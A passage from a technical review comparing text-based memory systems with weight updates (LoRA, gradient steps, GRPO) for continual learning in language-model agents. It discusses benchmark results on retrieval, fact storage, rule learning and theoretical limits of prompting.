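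To compare different tasks, the researchers express the gain as a share of the room for improvement. If an agent scores 0.5 without its accumulated state and 0.6 with it, and a perfect score is 1, the gain is 20 percent. The reward uses the same scale but measures every system from one starting point, GPT-5.4 without any accumulated state. These are the results for the five systems that ran on GPT-5.4, with 95 percent confidence intervals for all but Codex:

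| System | Reward, percent | Gain, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
| Notepad | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |
| Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| ACE | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |

Full history gained more than twice as much as the notepad or ACE. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history also beat the notepad, by 25.4 percent to 18.2, and was the best system in the study. But the paper's statement that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems is too broad, because Mem0 gained as much as full history, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 9.4 percent to 6.2.

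Each task has several variants, and the notepad's one advantage was that, with Sonnet, it carried more useful knowledge from one variant to the next than any other system. In the database task, for example, the variant changes when a migration halfway through the 40 questions renames tables and reformats columns. Full history with Sonnet was better at picking up new information between such changes. With GPT-5.4, full history carried almost nothing across them.

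The benchmark also suits keeping the full history because its sequences contain only tens of problems, so little needs to be left out. An agent that works in one repository for a year would have to compress its history or select from it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared raw and distilled memories made from the same attempts. On AppWorld, giving Qwen3.5-27B all the raw attempts raised its score from 66 to 73 percent. ACE without correct solutions reached 65 percent, while Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines, both reached 68. Only ACE with correct solutions did better than the raw attempts, at 76. Selections of 16 to 64 raw attempts gave little or no benefit, scoring between 65 and 68 percent, about the same as no memory.

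The researchers also gave agents a stream of grid puzzles modelled on ARC and let them choose whether to keep, delete or summarise their experience. The agents mostly kept the raw solutions, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise after every round. Removing the option to summarise made no difference. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) collects several other studies in which a simple baseline beats a purpose-built memory.

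Distilled strategies can still work better than raw attempts, especially if the system writes them as it needs them. In *ADAMEM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores successful attempts in full. During a task, the system finds a past attempt that passed through a similar situation, and the model uses it to write a short strategy for the current step. The full attempt stays in storage, so a poor strategy does not permanently damage the memory.

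On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B completed 45.2 percent of tasks without a memory, 59.3 percent when it read retrieved past attempts directly, and 65.5 percent when it first turned them into a strategy at every step. When it wrote strategies with no past attempts to draw on, it completed only 34.8 percent, fewer than without a memory. The standard deviations are between two and five points, so the advantage of strategies over raw attempts is likely but not certain.

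Strategies also transferred between models better than full attempts did. In a harder version of the game with unfamiliar rooms, Gemma-3-27B completed 37.6 percent of tasks without a memory. Giving it a full attempt recorded by Qwen lowered this to 30.6 percent, while giving it a strategy distilled by Qwen raised it to 44.8 percent. With ADAMEM, Gemma wrote its own strategies from Qwen's attempts and completed 49.5 percent.

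These results are compatible with the success of full history elsewhere. Larger models that could see the entire record did best with raw attempts, while a small model, or one reading another model's attempts, did best with strategies. Retrieving 16 attempts instead of one widened the gap for Qwen3-4B, lowering its success rate from 52.1 to 47.8 percent when it read the attempts in full and raising it from 54.0 to 64.0 percent with ADAMEM.

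Agents can also save what they learn as code, which can leave a value variable where a plain note often wrongly records it as fixed. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Claude Opus 5 through m0r0, a puzzle game in which the direction of a control reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. In two runs, it then rewrote its saved script to take the direction as a parameter. At the following level, it tried both values and found the right one within a few moves. In the third run, it only corrected the stored value, and it failed again when the direction changed back.

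The parameter worked because, unlike the fixed value, it recorded what could change. A written note such as "check the direction first" could do the same, but the agent's notes in these runs only repeated the old value. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) goes further and stores experience as executable code tied to the objects in an environment. It argues that a growing collection of free text becomes repetitive and contradictory, and is hard to check.

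### What to retrieve, and when

When a memory is too large for the prompt, the system has to choose which entries to include. Systems usually pick the entries whose embeddings are most similar to the task's, but the most similar entries are not always the most useful. In the database task, for example, an old note about the price column would still be the closest match to a question about prices even if the migration had changed the column's format.

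Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, describe how old and new experiences compete at retrieval. Freezing the weights prevents new training from overwriting old knowledge, but old and new entries can still push each other out of the prompt. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a plan that worked on an earlier task may assume objects or commands that the current one doesn't have. It proposes keeping the plan's structure and repairing the actions that no longer apply.

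Part of the problem is that many systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, when the agent knows least about what it will need. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared this with ADAMEM in its economical mode, in which the agent keeps one strategy until it decides that it needs a new one. The table gives success rates in percent, except for WebShop, an online shopping simulation scored from 0 to 100. HotpotQA requires searching several documents to answer a question.

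| Memory | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 71.4 | 39.7 |
| Past attempt, retrieved at the start | 52.2 | 65.4 | 40.4 |
| Distilled strategy, retrieved at the start | 51.2 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| ADAMEM | 58.2 | 74.2 | 41.1 |

On WebShop, retrieving either kind of memory at the start gave worse results than using no memory. Every task begins on the same uninformative home page, so the system tended to retrieve past attempts that had little to do with the purchase. ADAMEM could retrieve memories later, once the agent had search results to compare with past ones. On HotpotQA, the differences are too small to mean much.

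The second row uses a method called Synapse, and the third is based on ReasoningBank. The researchers built every memory from successful attempts only, so the third row doesn't test ReasoningBank's use of failures. They also filled the memories from training tasks before the test and added nothing during it. The results therefore concern how to use a memory, and don't show that a memory would improve over a stream of tasks.

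In familiar rooms, reading one raw attempt at the start gave 52.1 percent, while reading newly retrieved raw attempts at every step gave 59.3 percent. Retrieving at every step, without any distillation, therefore seems to have added about as much as turning the attempts into strategies did.

Agents are not very good at deciding when to retrieve memory. When ADAMEM let the agent choose at each step whether to retrieve, it did so about a third of the time and completed 54.5 percent of tasks, compared with 65.5 percent when it had to retrieve at every step. In one example, the agent followed a strategy of searching the cabinets for soap that was on the countertop, noticed that it was making no progress, and asked for a new strategy. In another, it concluded that it hadn't searched enough and kept following a bad plan. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, also places these decisions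 inside the agent's working loop, on the grounds that the value of a past experience depends on the agent's current state.

The other way to improve retrieval is to organise what is stored. A search for the five most similar entries may return five versions of the same advice. *LifeMem* (2026) groups past attempts that follow the same workflow, and it outperformed methods without such groups in five agent settings. Those methods increasingly retrieved irrelevant attempts as their memories filled up.

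*Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* learns the groups statistically. After solving a problem, the model writes down a short strategy, such as "use modular arithmetic", and the system computes its embedding e. In the simplest version, the strategy joins an existing group k with a probability proportional to

n_k · p(e | group k)

and starts a new group with a probability proportional to

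γ · p₀(e)

Here n_k is the number of strategies already in group k, p(e | group k) measures how well the new strategy fits with them, p₀(e) measures how plausible the new strategy is before the system has seen any group, and γ sets how readily new groups form. Suppose group A has 30 strategies and a fit of 0.1, group B has 5 and a fit of 0.9, and γ · p₀(e) is 0.5. The scores are then 3 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.5 for a new group, which give probabilities of 38, 56 and 6 percent when divided by their sum. The number of groups can grow with experience, so nobody has to fix it in advance.

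In the full version, mathematics and physics share the same groups but with different weights. During the test, the system starts a new group for a strategy only if the probability of a new group passes a threshold. Otherwise, it spreads the strategy across the existing groups that fit. To retrieve strategies, it scores the groups against the question in a similar way and adds one representative strategy from each of the best groups to the prompt.

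The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-32B. All the methods began with strategies extracted from other problems. The Omni-MATH results cover only the harder questions in that benchmark, and PhysReason contains physics problems. K-means is a standard way of sorting items into a fixed number of groups.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH | PhysReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, fixed memory | 75.6 | 17.8 | 21.7 |
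| K-means groups, fixed memory | 73.3 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| Bayesian groups, fixed memory | 77.8 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet with retrieval, updated | 78.9 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| ACE, updated | 78.9 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| K-means groups, updated | 74.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Bayesian groups, updated | 82.2 | 26.6 | 31.3 |

Grouping doesn't always help. With a fixed memory, k-means did worse than plain similarity search on two of the three tests, although it had as many groups as the Bayesian method, so how the system forms and chooses groups evidently matters. The Bayesian method's lead over ACE on AIME is weak evidence, because it is only three answers out of 90, from three runs of 30 questions. Its leads on the 916 Omni-MATH and 226 PhysReason problems are more convincing, and it also beat ACE on all three tests with IBM's Granite-4.2-30B.

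The mined strategies were an important part of this success. With no memory, Qwen3-32B scored 16.4 percent on PhysReason. When each system started with an empty memory, the model scored 15.9 percent with the cumulative Dynamic Cheatsheet, 17.7 with ACE and 20.5 with the Bayesian method. Starting with the mined strategies raised the Bayesian method's score to 31.3 percent. The Bayesian method also collected strategies from both right and wrong solutions and had no way to identify the poor ones, though better grouping may have compensated for some of them.

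## What weight updates and text memory each retain

People can read a text memory to see what it contains, but they can't read updated weights this way. A lower loss or a higher score shows only that something useful changed, not whether the model learned a style, a fact, a rule or a skill. In the database example, the usual layout of the queries is a style, the unit of the Electronics prices is a fact, dividing those prices by 100 is a rule, and joining ten cryptic tables correctly is a skill.

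Experiments that test style, facts, rules and skills separately suggest a rough division between weight updates and text memory. Gradient steps on raw text store style well and facts badly, so facts are safer in text memory. Either can hold a rule, but weights do so only if the training includes practice in applying it. Weight updates work better for skills that take hundreds of examples to learn.

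### Style without details

Saka's gradient steps made books and court opinions easier to predict. To find out whether the updated weights also held the content, Saka asked questions about long documents under three conditions:

1. The frozen model answers with the whole document in its prompt.
2. The frozen model answers with only the last 2,048 tokens.
3. The model reads the whole document in chunks of 512 tokens, taking one gradient step after each. It then answers with the updated weights and only the last 2,048 tokens.

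If the weights had stored the document, the scores in the last column below would lie between the other two. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test | Model | Whole document | Short window | Short window, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84 | 32 | 31 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 87 | 40 | 38 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81 | 18 | 18 |
| Fact hidden in 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 | 12 |
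| Fact hidden in 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| Topic of a Supreme Court opinion | Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Whether a contract supports a claim | Qwen3.8-27B | 69 | 61 | 60 |
| Next citation in a court opinion | Qwen3.8-27B | 25 | 21 | 20 |

The updates recovered almost nothing. On one benchmark, LongBench-v2, they at first seemed to recover five points on 60 questions, but the gain shrank to 1.3 points on 149 questions. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative than those for Qwen3.8-27B, which is a hybrid model. The same updates barely improved Qwen3.8-27B's predictions, so there was less reason to expect it to remember anything.

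The training was very light. A 4,000-token document gives about eight gradient steps, and the model trains on each detail once. The test shows that the updates that improved prediction don't store details, but it doesn't show whether heavier training would.

### Writing a fact into the weights

Saka also tried heavier training, with repeated passes over a single sentence. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of false statements that a model can't have already learned, such as that Paris is in Italy. One gradient step left Qwen3-4B's recall at 3 percent, the same as with no training. Fifty passes at a learning rate of 0.001 raised it to 23 percent, and 20 passes at 0.01 raised it to 50 percent. With the fact in the prompt, recall was 83 percent.

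These figures are for rephrased questions. When the question repeated the training sentence's wording, 20 passes at the higher rate gave perfect recall, which suggests that the model had learned to complete a particular string. A second experiment makes this clearer. Saka trained Qwen3.8-27B on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout, then asked rephrased questions in two formats:

| Format of the test question | Fact in the prompt | Fact in the weights |
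|---|---|---|
| Plain layout, as in training | 53% | 78% |
| The model's usual chat format | 80% | 30% |

Saka's abstract gives figures only for the chat layout. In the plain layout, updating the weights worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. The facts were in the weights, but the model could use most of them only when the question looked like the training data.

Training on facts also damaged other abilities. After Qwen3-4B was trained on 30 facts in a row, its score on GSM8K fell from 86.5 to 48.5 percent under strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format. Under lenient marking, which accepts the right number anywhere, the score fell from 86 to 72 percent. So about 24 points of the 38-point loss came from correct answers in the wrong format, and about 14 from wrong answers. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not fall, so testing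 on MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. The model could recall only 23 percent of the 30 facts when Saka rephrased the questions. Training at a fifth of the rate stored less than half as much and still lowered the GSM8K score by 36 points under strict marking.

### Why a lower loss need not mean recall

An experiment by Song and colleagues with invented facts shows that loss can fall without the model giving the correct answer. The facts were access codes, such as `lixume-235` for the "novari archive". One gradient step lowered the loss on the direct answer by 0.50 to 0.67 nats, depending on the model. But none of the three models gave a correct code in 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, rephrased or delayed. The smallest model often answered "1234567890" instead.

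The loss on one code fell from 5.29 to 4.70 nats, which means its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. That is a large relative gain, but a model that always picks the most probable token will still pick a different one.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LoRA Remembers?* that a token with a probability above one half, which means a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), must be the most probable one. If every token in a passage passes this threshold, a model that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the passage exactly. A token with a probability below one half can still be the most probable, depending on how the remaining probability is spread.

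A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model will predict every token correctly. If 99 tokens in a 100-token passage have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the average loss is only 0.033 nats, but the model will probably get the difficult token wrong, and everything it writes afterwards will follow from that mistake. In one set of experiments by Xu and colleagues, 28 percent of the failed runs first went wrong at the same position.

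More training can push the codes over the threshold. Song and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and checked 144 unrelated answers for damage:

| Gradient steps | Direct recall | Rephrased recall | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

By the time the model could recall most of the codes, it had lost nearly all of its answers to unrelated questions. A setting between 4 and 16 steps may work better, but the researchers did not test one. They also tried one-step updates on 24 preferences and 24 procedures, which produced no correct behaviour.

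### Three levels of evidence for memory

Song and colleagues argue that readers often take results like lower loss as evidence of memory. They propose three levels of evidence:

- **S (stream or domain adaptation):** the model predicts nearby text better, or does better on the kind of task it has just trained on.
- **B (bridge):** a test suggests that the model's weights or internal state hold the information, for instance because the model can find a detail in text it has compressed.
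- **D (deployment):** something the model met once or a few times changes its later behaviour when the original text is gone. Depending on the claim, tests should cover rephrased and delayed questions, corrections to old information, and damage to unrelated behaviour.

A claim at level D also requires comparing the weight updates with a text memory that holds the same information. The updates don't have to perform better, since they may have other advantages, such as taking up no room in the prompt.

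The researchers graded 24 papers on this scale. They graded dynamic evaluation S, and TTT-E2E and TTT-Discover B. The only six papers graded D were benchmarks that test assistants' memory, so no weight-update method in the sample had reached D. One person did the grading, and some papers were borderline between S and B, but moving those would not change the conclusion.

The scale doesn't rank methods by usefulness. TTT-Discover's record-breaking programs are valuable whether or not the model remembers anything about its user.

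### How much an adapter can hold

A LoRA adapter can store facts exactly if it is large enough and the training is thorough. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on phone books of invented names and numbers and measured the percentage of entries that the model reproduced exactly:

| Model and training | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 59.3 |
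| Llama 3.1 8B, focused | 1.8 | 34.0 | 70.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 2.3 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, focused | 8.5 | 37.8 | 86.5 | 100 |

The focused version, the researchers' own method, concentrates on tokens still below the threshold, especially those around the first error. For Llama at rank 64, it raised recall from 59 to 100 percent with no extra weights.

For an adapter of rank r and a text of ℓ tokens, they found that training reduces the loss by about

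ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

The constants C, α, β and b depend on the model and the text. A higher rank helps and a longer text hurts, both with diminishing effect. The formula fits closely, but the researchers left out runs that ended with a loss below 0.69 nats, so it describes adapters that haven't yet fully learned their text.

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern with ranks from 2 to 1,024. Every adapter eventually filled up. Higher ranks held more in total, but low ranks held more per trainable parameter.

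The form of the training data also matters. Back and colleagues trained adapters on recent research papers and had a language model grade the answers. With Llama 3.1, adapters trained on the raw text scored 3.19, and those trained on questions and answers generated from it scored 5.89. Adapters trained on a mixture of the raw text, questions, summaries and rewrites scored 6.82. The differences also reflect the amount of training data, since the full mixture was about four times as long as the raw text.

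The next experiment compared adapters with reading on two sets of questions about long texts, NarrativeQA and QuALITY. A model with an adapter had to answer without seeing the text. NarrativeQA is scored by how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, and QuALITY is multiple choice.

| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B, NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY | Qwen3-8B, NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B, QuALITY |
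|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor adapter | 13.1 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| Adapter | 27.1 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 29.2 | 63.8 | 31.2 | 64.5 |
| Full text in the prompt | 33.8 | 70.2 | 35.2 | 72.9 |

The adapters captured one-half to two-thirds of the benefit of having the full text in the prompt on NarrativeQA, and about 27 to 39 percent on QuALITY. This is much more than the updates in Saka's three-condition test recovered, so thorough training on a document can store some of its content. Part of the NarrativeQA gain may come from style, because answers phrased like the reference score higher. Putting the text in the prompt still worked better in all four comparisons.

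### Drawing conclusions from what was learned

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw conclusions from the same information when it was given in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The test statements followed from the information but did not appear in it. Most of the datasets used invented words so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

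The largest gap was on a set of facts about fictional celebrities. Each sentence gave a name and then a description, and the model had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it favoured names that had come at the end of other training sentences, whatever the description. Its low score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

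The gap was smaller on the other tests. Context did somewhat better than fine-tuning on invented-word comparisons and much better on syllogisms. Fine-tuning on a larger set of articles about 110 connected categories did let the model reverse some relations, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, the model struggled to draw conclusions with either method. Context also did better in a preliminary test of an invented mathematical procedure, especially with few examples.

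In the database example, a text note that Electronics prices are in cents can help the model answer both "What unit are these prices in?" and "Which group stores its prices in cents?" A weight update that makes the model divide those prices by 100 may not help it answer either question.

The weights can hold conclusions that follow from the material if those conclusions are in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had the model read the material in its prompt and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The model therefore drew the conclusions before fine-tuning instead of when it was asked a question. The fine-tuned model often did better than the model with the material in its prompt.

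This agrees with Back and colleagues' finding that questions and summaries make better training data than raw text. But in one of Saka's experiments, adding three question-and-answer pairs that the model wrote itself lowered recall of CounterFact statements from 50 to 27 percent. The pairs may have been too few or of poor quality. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024, so the size of the gaps may differ in newer models.

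### Practising a rule instead of reciting it

The same applies to rules. In another of Saka's experiments, a model played a game with 24 possible rules about sets of three whole numbers. It asked yes-or-no questions until it had identified the likely rule. Saka then tried two ways to put that rule into the weights.

In the first method, Saka trained the model 20 times on the sentence stating the rule. In the second, a form of context distillation, the model judged new examples with the rule in its prompt, and Saka recorded the probability it gave each answer. Saka then trained the model to give probabilities closer to these without the rule in its prompt.

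Each score below is the probability that the model ranks an example that fits the rule higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.50. "Late layers" refers to the MLP matrices that Saka updated in the earlier experiments.

| Training | Model | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence stating the rule, late layers | Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model's own judgments, late layers | Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.86 |
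| Model's own judgments, LoRA | Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's own judgments, LoRA | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correct answers, late layers | Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.97 |

After training on a sentence stating the rule, the model could recite the rule perfectly but could not apply it at all. After training on judgments it had made with the rule in its prompt, it applied the rule almost as well without the prompt. Training on correct answers instead improved its performance further, because it no longer copied the prompted model's mistakes.

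Both methods changed the late layers by a similar amount, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. The next-token loss on a repeated sentence rewards making that sentence more probable, but the weights this changes also affect everything else the model writes. Saka suggests this is why the model trained on facts stopped giving its GSM8K answers in the required format. Training on judgments, by contrast, rewards only changing the decision about each example.

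Saka also reports that training on judgments changed the GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points, although it moved the weights further than training on the 30 facts did. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the judgments taught one rule to an eight-billion-parameter model, while the 30 facts were taught to a model half that size. Even the comparison in the table favours training on judgments, because the test asked for exactly the kind of answer the model had practised. Asking the trained model to state its rule in words would show whether it had learned more than how to give that kind of answer.

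The amount of training still matters. A LoRA adapter trained on correct answers at four times the usual rate learned the rule almost perfectly, scoring 0.995, but the model's score for following a different rule in its prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59. With gentler training on the model's own judgments, that score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81.

### Skills that take many examples

Distillation can't teach a model more than its prompt does. Saka showed this with CaseHOLD, a test in which the model chooses the correct statement of what a court decided. Qwen3-8B scored 69.0 percent with no examples and 66.5 percent with a few in its prompt. Distillation, which trained the model on its own prompted judgments, gave 65.5 percent. Training a LoRA adapter on correct answers gave 74.5 percent with 256 examples and 77.5 percent with 1,024.

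The test has 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points. The best result probably reflects a real improvement, but the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the best case, updating the weights provided something that a few examples in the prompt did not. A fairer test of context would put hundreds of examples in the prompt as well.

The studies differ in how they train on the examples as well as in how many they use. Akyürek and colleagues improved results on BIG-Bench Hard by training on ten examples arranged as practice exercises. Saka trained two models on the text of four CaseHOLD examples with the ordinary next-token loss, and their scores changed by no more than a point.

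A model trained on correct answers can still memorise them without learning the rule that produced them. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 results of the formula 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30. At rank 16, ordinary training gave perfect recall of the training pairs but only 41 percent accuracy on new ones. Their focused method reached 54 percent on new pairs. A text memory could hold the formula in one line, and any model that can do the arithmetic could apply it to every pair.

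### Where text memory falls short

With text memory, models can lose track of information in a long prompt well before it fills the context window. Back and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they put a 64,000-token phone book in the prompt. A set of small adapters did much better, provided that the system always chose the right one. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of their largest datasets in the prompt because longer contexts caused interference.

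A weak model may gain almost nothing from a long text in its prompt. Back and colleagues tested four models on QuALITY. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, scored 25.8 percent without the text and 26.0 percent with it. An adapter raised the score to 29.9 percent.

A search of text memory can also return the wrong entry when other entries are similar or outdated. Song and colleagues stored their access codes as notes and retrieved them by keyword search. In the easy version, the search found the right note every time and the model gave all 48 codes correctly. When they reworded the notes and added similar ones about backup codes, the top result was wrong for all 48 questions. When the store held both an old code and its correction, the old code ranked first in all 24 cases. The right note was nearly always among the top three, so a system that checked dates or compared several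 notes could have found it.

With the old note deleted, the models gave only the corrected code in 68 of 72 cases and both codes in the other four. After a one-step weight update on the correction, they did not give either code in any of the 72 cases.

### What no prompt can make a model do

Suppose the right note is in the prompt and the model reads it. There may still be tasks that no note can teach. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, base an argument for this on how attention works. When a model processes a token, each attention head divides its attention among the available positions, in shares that add up to one. A note adds new positions, which take a share a of the total. The attention to each original position then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a, and the head's output changes from t to

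a·v + (1 − a)·t

where v is the value contributed by the note. Suppose three words in a question receive 60, 30 and 10 percent of the attention, and a note takes half. The words then receive 30, 15 and 5 percent, and the first still gets twice as much as the second. A weight update can change these proportions, but the note can't.

In one experiment, researchers used a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but a trained prefix (a set of vectors placed before the input at every layer) did not. A text prompt would have failed too, because any text prompt has an equivalent prefix. The researchers conclude that prompts can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

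The derivation assumes that the layer's input stays the same, as it does in the first layer. In later layers, the proportions can change because the note has already altered what the model computed for the question. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called these methods "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version changed "strictly" to "potentially".

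*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns considerably, and more so when they are long relative to the input. This is compatible with the finding that prefixes leave the proportions of attention within the input fixed, since a prefix can still change the overall pattern by taking attention away from the input as a whole. But the prefixes in these experiments still performed badly, so the researchers doubted that fixed attention was the reason.

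Other theoretical results depend on whether the model is chosen to suit the task. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right prompt. It also proves that a given single transformer layer cannot memorise some datasets, however long the prompt. A deployed system's model is already fixed, as in the second result.

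*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which uses the evidence in its prompt to weigh the possibilities it saw in training. If a model was trained only on coins that land heads either 30 or 70 percent of the time, a prompt can shift its prediction toward either rate, but making it predict heads with a probability of 90 percent requires changing its weights.

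Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a prompt made of ordinary tokens has little effect on the average loss over a long answer if the prompt is much shorter than the answer, because its influence fades as the model writes. A prompt that is far too long can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions of the same length that end in the same token.

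These results hold for sufficiently extreme lengths, but they don't show at what length problems begin for a particular model. The full-history prompts in Continual Learning Bench included many past attempts and still gave some of the best results.

Yu and colleagues also derived how many examples it takes to guarantee that a note that works on them will work on new ones. For a note of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, it would take nearly a million examples to be 95 percent confident that performance on the original and new examples differs by less than 10 percentage points. The number is so large because the guarantee has to cover even the strangest note that happens to fit the examples. Useful notes need far fewer examples, because a model writes notes that make sense to it and doesn't search through every possible string.

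The theory therefore shows that every fixed model has limits, but gives little idea of which everyday tasks exceed them. A large model trained on millions of programs doesn't need new weights to sort in descending order. For harder tasks, it may be hard to tell whether a prompt would be enough, because Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

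## Direct comparisons on the same streams of tasks

Papers on text memory and papers on weight updates rarely use the same model, tasks and feedback, so comparing their reported gains reveals little. Several studies from 2026 tested both methods on the same tasks, with conflicting results. In the most thorough one, replaying past attempts in the prompt improved the success rate two and a half times as much as training the weights did. In another, training the weights nearly tripled the success rate, while a text memory slightly lowered it.

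### Four environments, 109 tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues built four streams of tasks, with each stream set in one environment. In the first, the agent fixes 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. In the second, it carries out 21 AppWorld tasks that centre on the file system. In the third, it measures a temperature or a melting point in 22 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a laboratory. In the fourth, it repairs 44 faulty SQL queries on one financial database from the BIRD-Critic benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning mode off, worked through every stream in five random orders and made 16 scored attempts at each task. All the systems got the same kind of feedback and learned only from their own attempts.

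The text memory was raw replay, in four variants. Each variant stored either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only successful attempts, with at most one per task. When the space for past attempts ran out, the variant either dropped the oldest or stopped adding new ones. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five orders, for the two variants that stopped adding attempts.

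| System | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Replay, failures included | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Replay, successes only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Replay, failures included, with GRPO | 39.9 | 69.4 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 49.8 |
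| Replay, successes only, with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Replay, successes only, with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

GRPO beat the unadapted model in 19 of the 20 combinations of environment and order, but even the weakest replay variant beat GRPO by 6.5 points on average.

Combining replay with GRPO gave the highest score, but only 2.2 points above the best replay variant alone. The difference ranged from −0.6 to +6.7 points across the five task orders, and the average has a standard error of about 1.3. GRPO also raised the mean under all four replay variants, which is better evidence that it helps. It added the most, 6.3 points, when the memory included failures. Removing the failures from that memory, without any training, added almost as much, 5.9 points.

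Replay did not lead on BIRD, where GRPO alone matched the best replay variant and replay that included failures gave no benefit. The researchers point out that this stream is about twice as long as the others, which gave GRPO 352 gradient steps instead of about 170. A lack of room for past attempts is a less likely reason, because the variant that admits failures and drops the oldest attempts still held attempts at about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the last BIRD task. On xarray, the same variant held attempts at only six of 21 earlier tasks but nearly tripled the success rate, to 39.4 percent.

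SDPO lowered the mean when used alone, mainly because it did so badly on AppWorld. Adding it to replay raised the mean under two variants and lowered it under the other two. The comparison with GRPO is uneven because SDPO had more attempts per task to learn from (48 versus 32) but took fewer gradient steps per task (three versus eight). The study therefore compares two complete recipes, and a different SDPO recipe might have done better.

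### What replay saves and what it skips

Judging by the agents' transcripts, replay seems to have helped by reducing the number of lookups. With past attempts in the prompt, the agent spent fewer turns searching the xarray code and looking around the simulated laboratory, and on AppWorld it almost stopped consulting the documentation. Even its successful attempts were shorter than those of the frozen model. With GRPO, the agent looked things up about as often as before. Mirtaheri and colleagues attribute this to GRPO reinforcing whole successful attempts, including the lookups in them.

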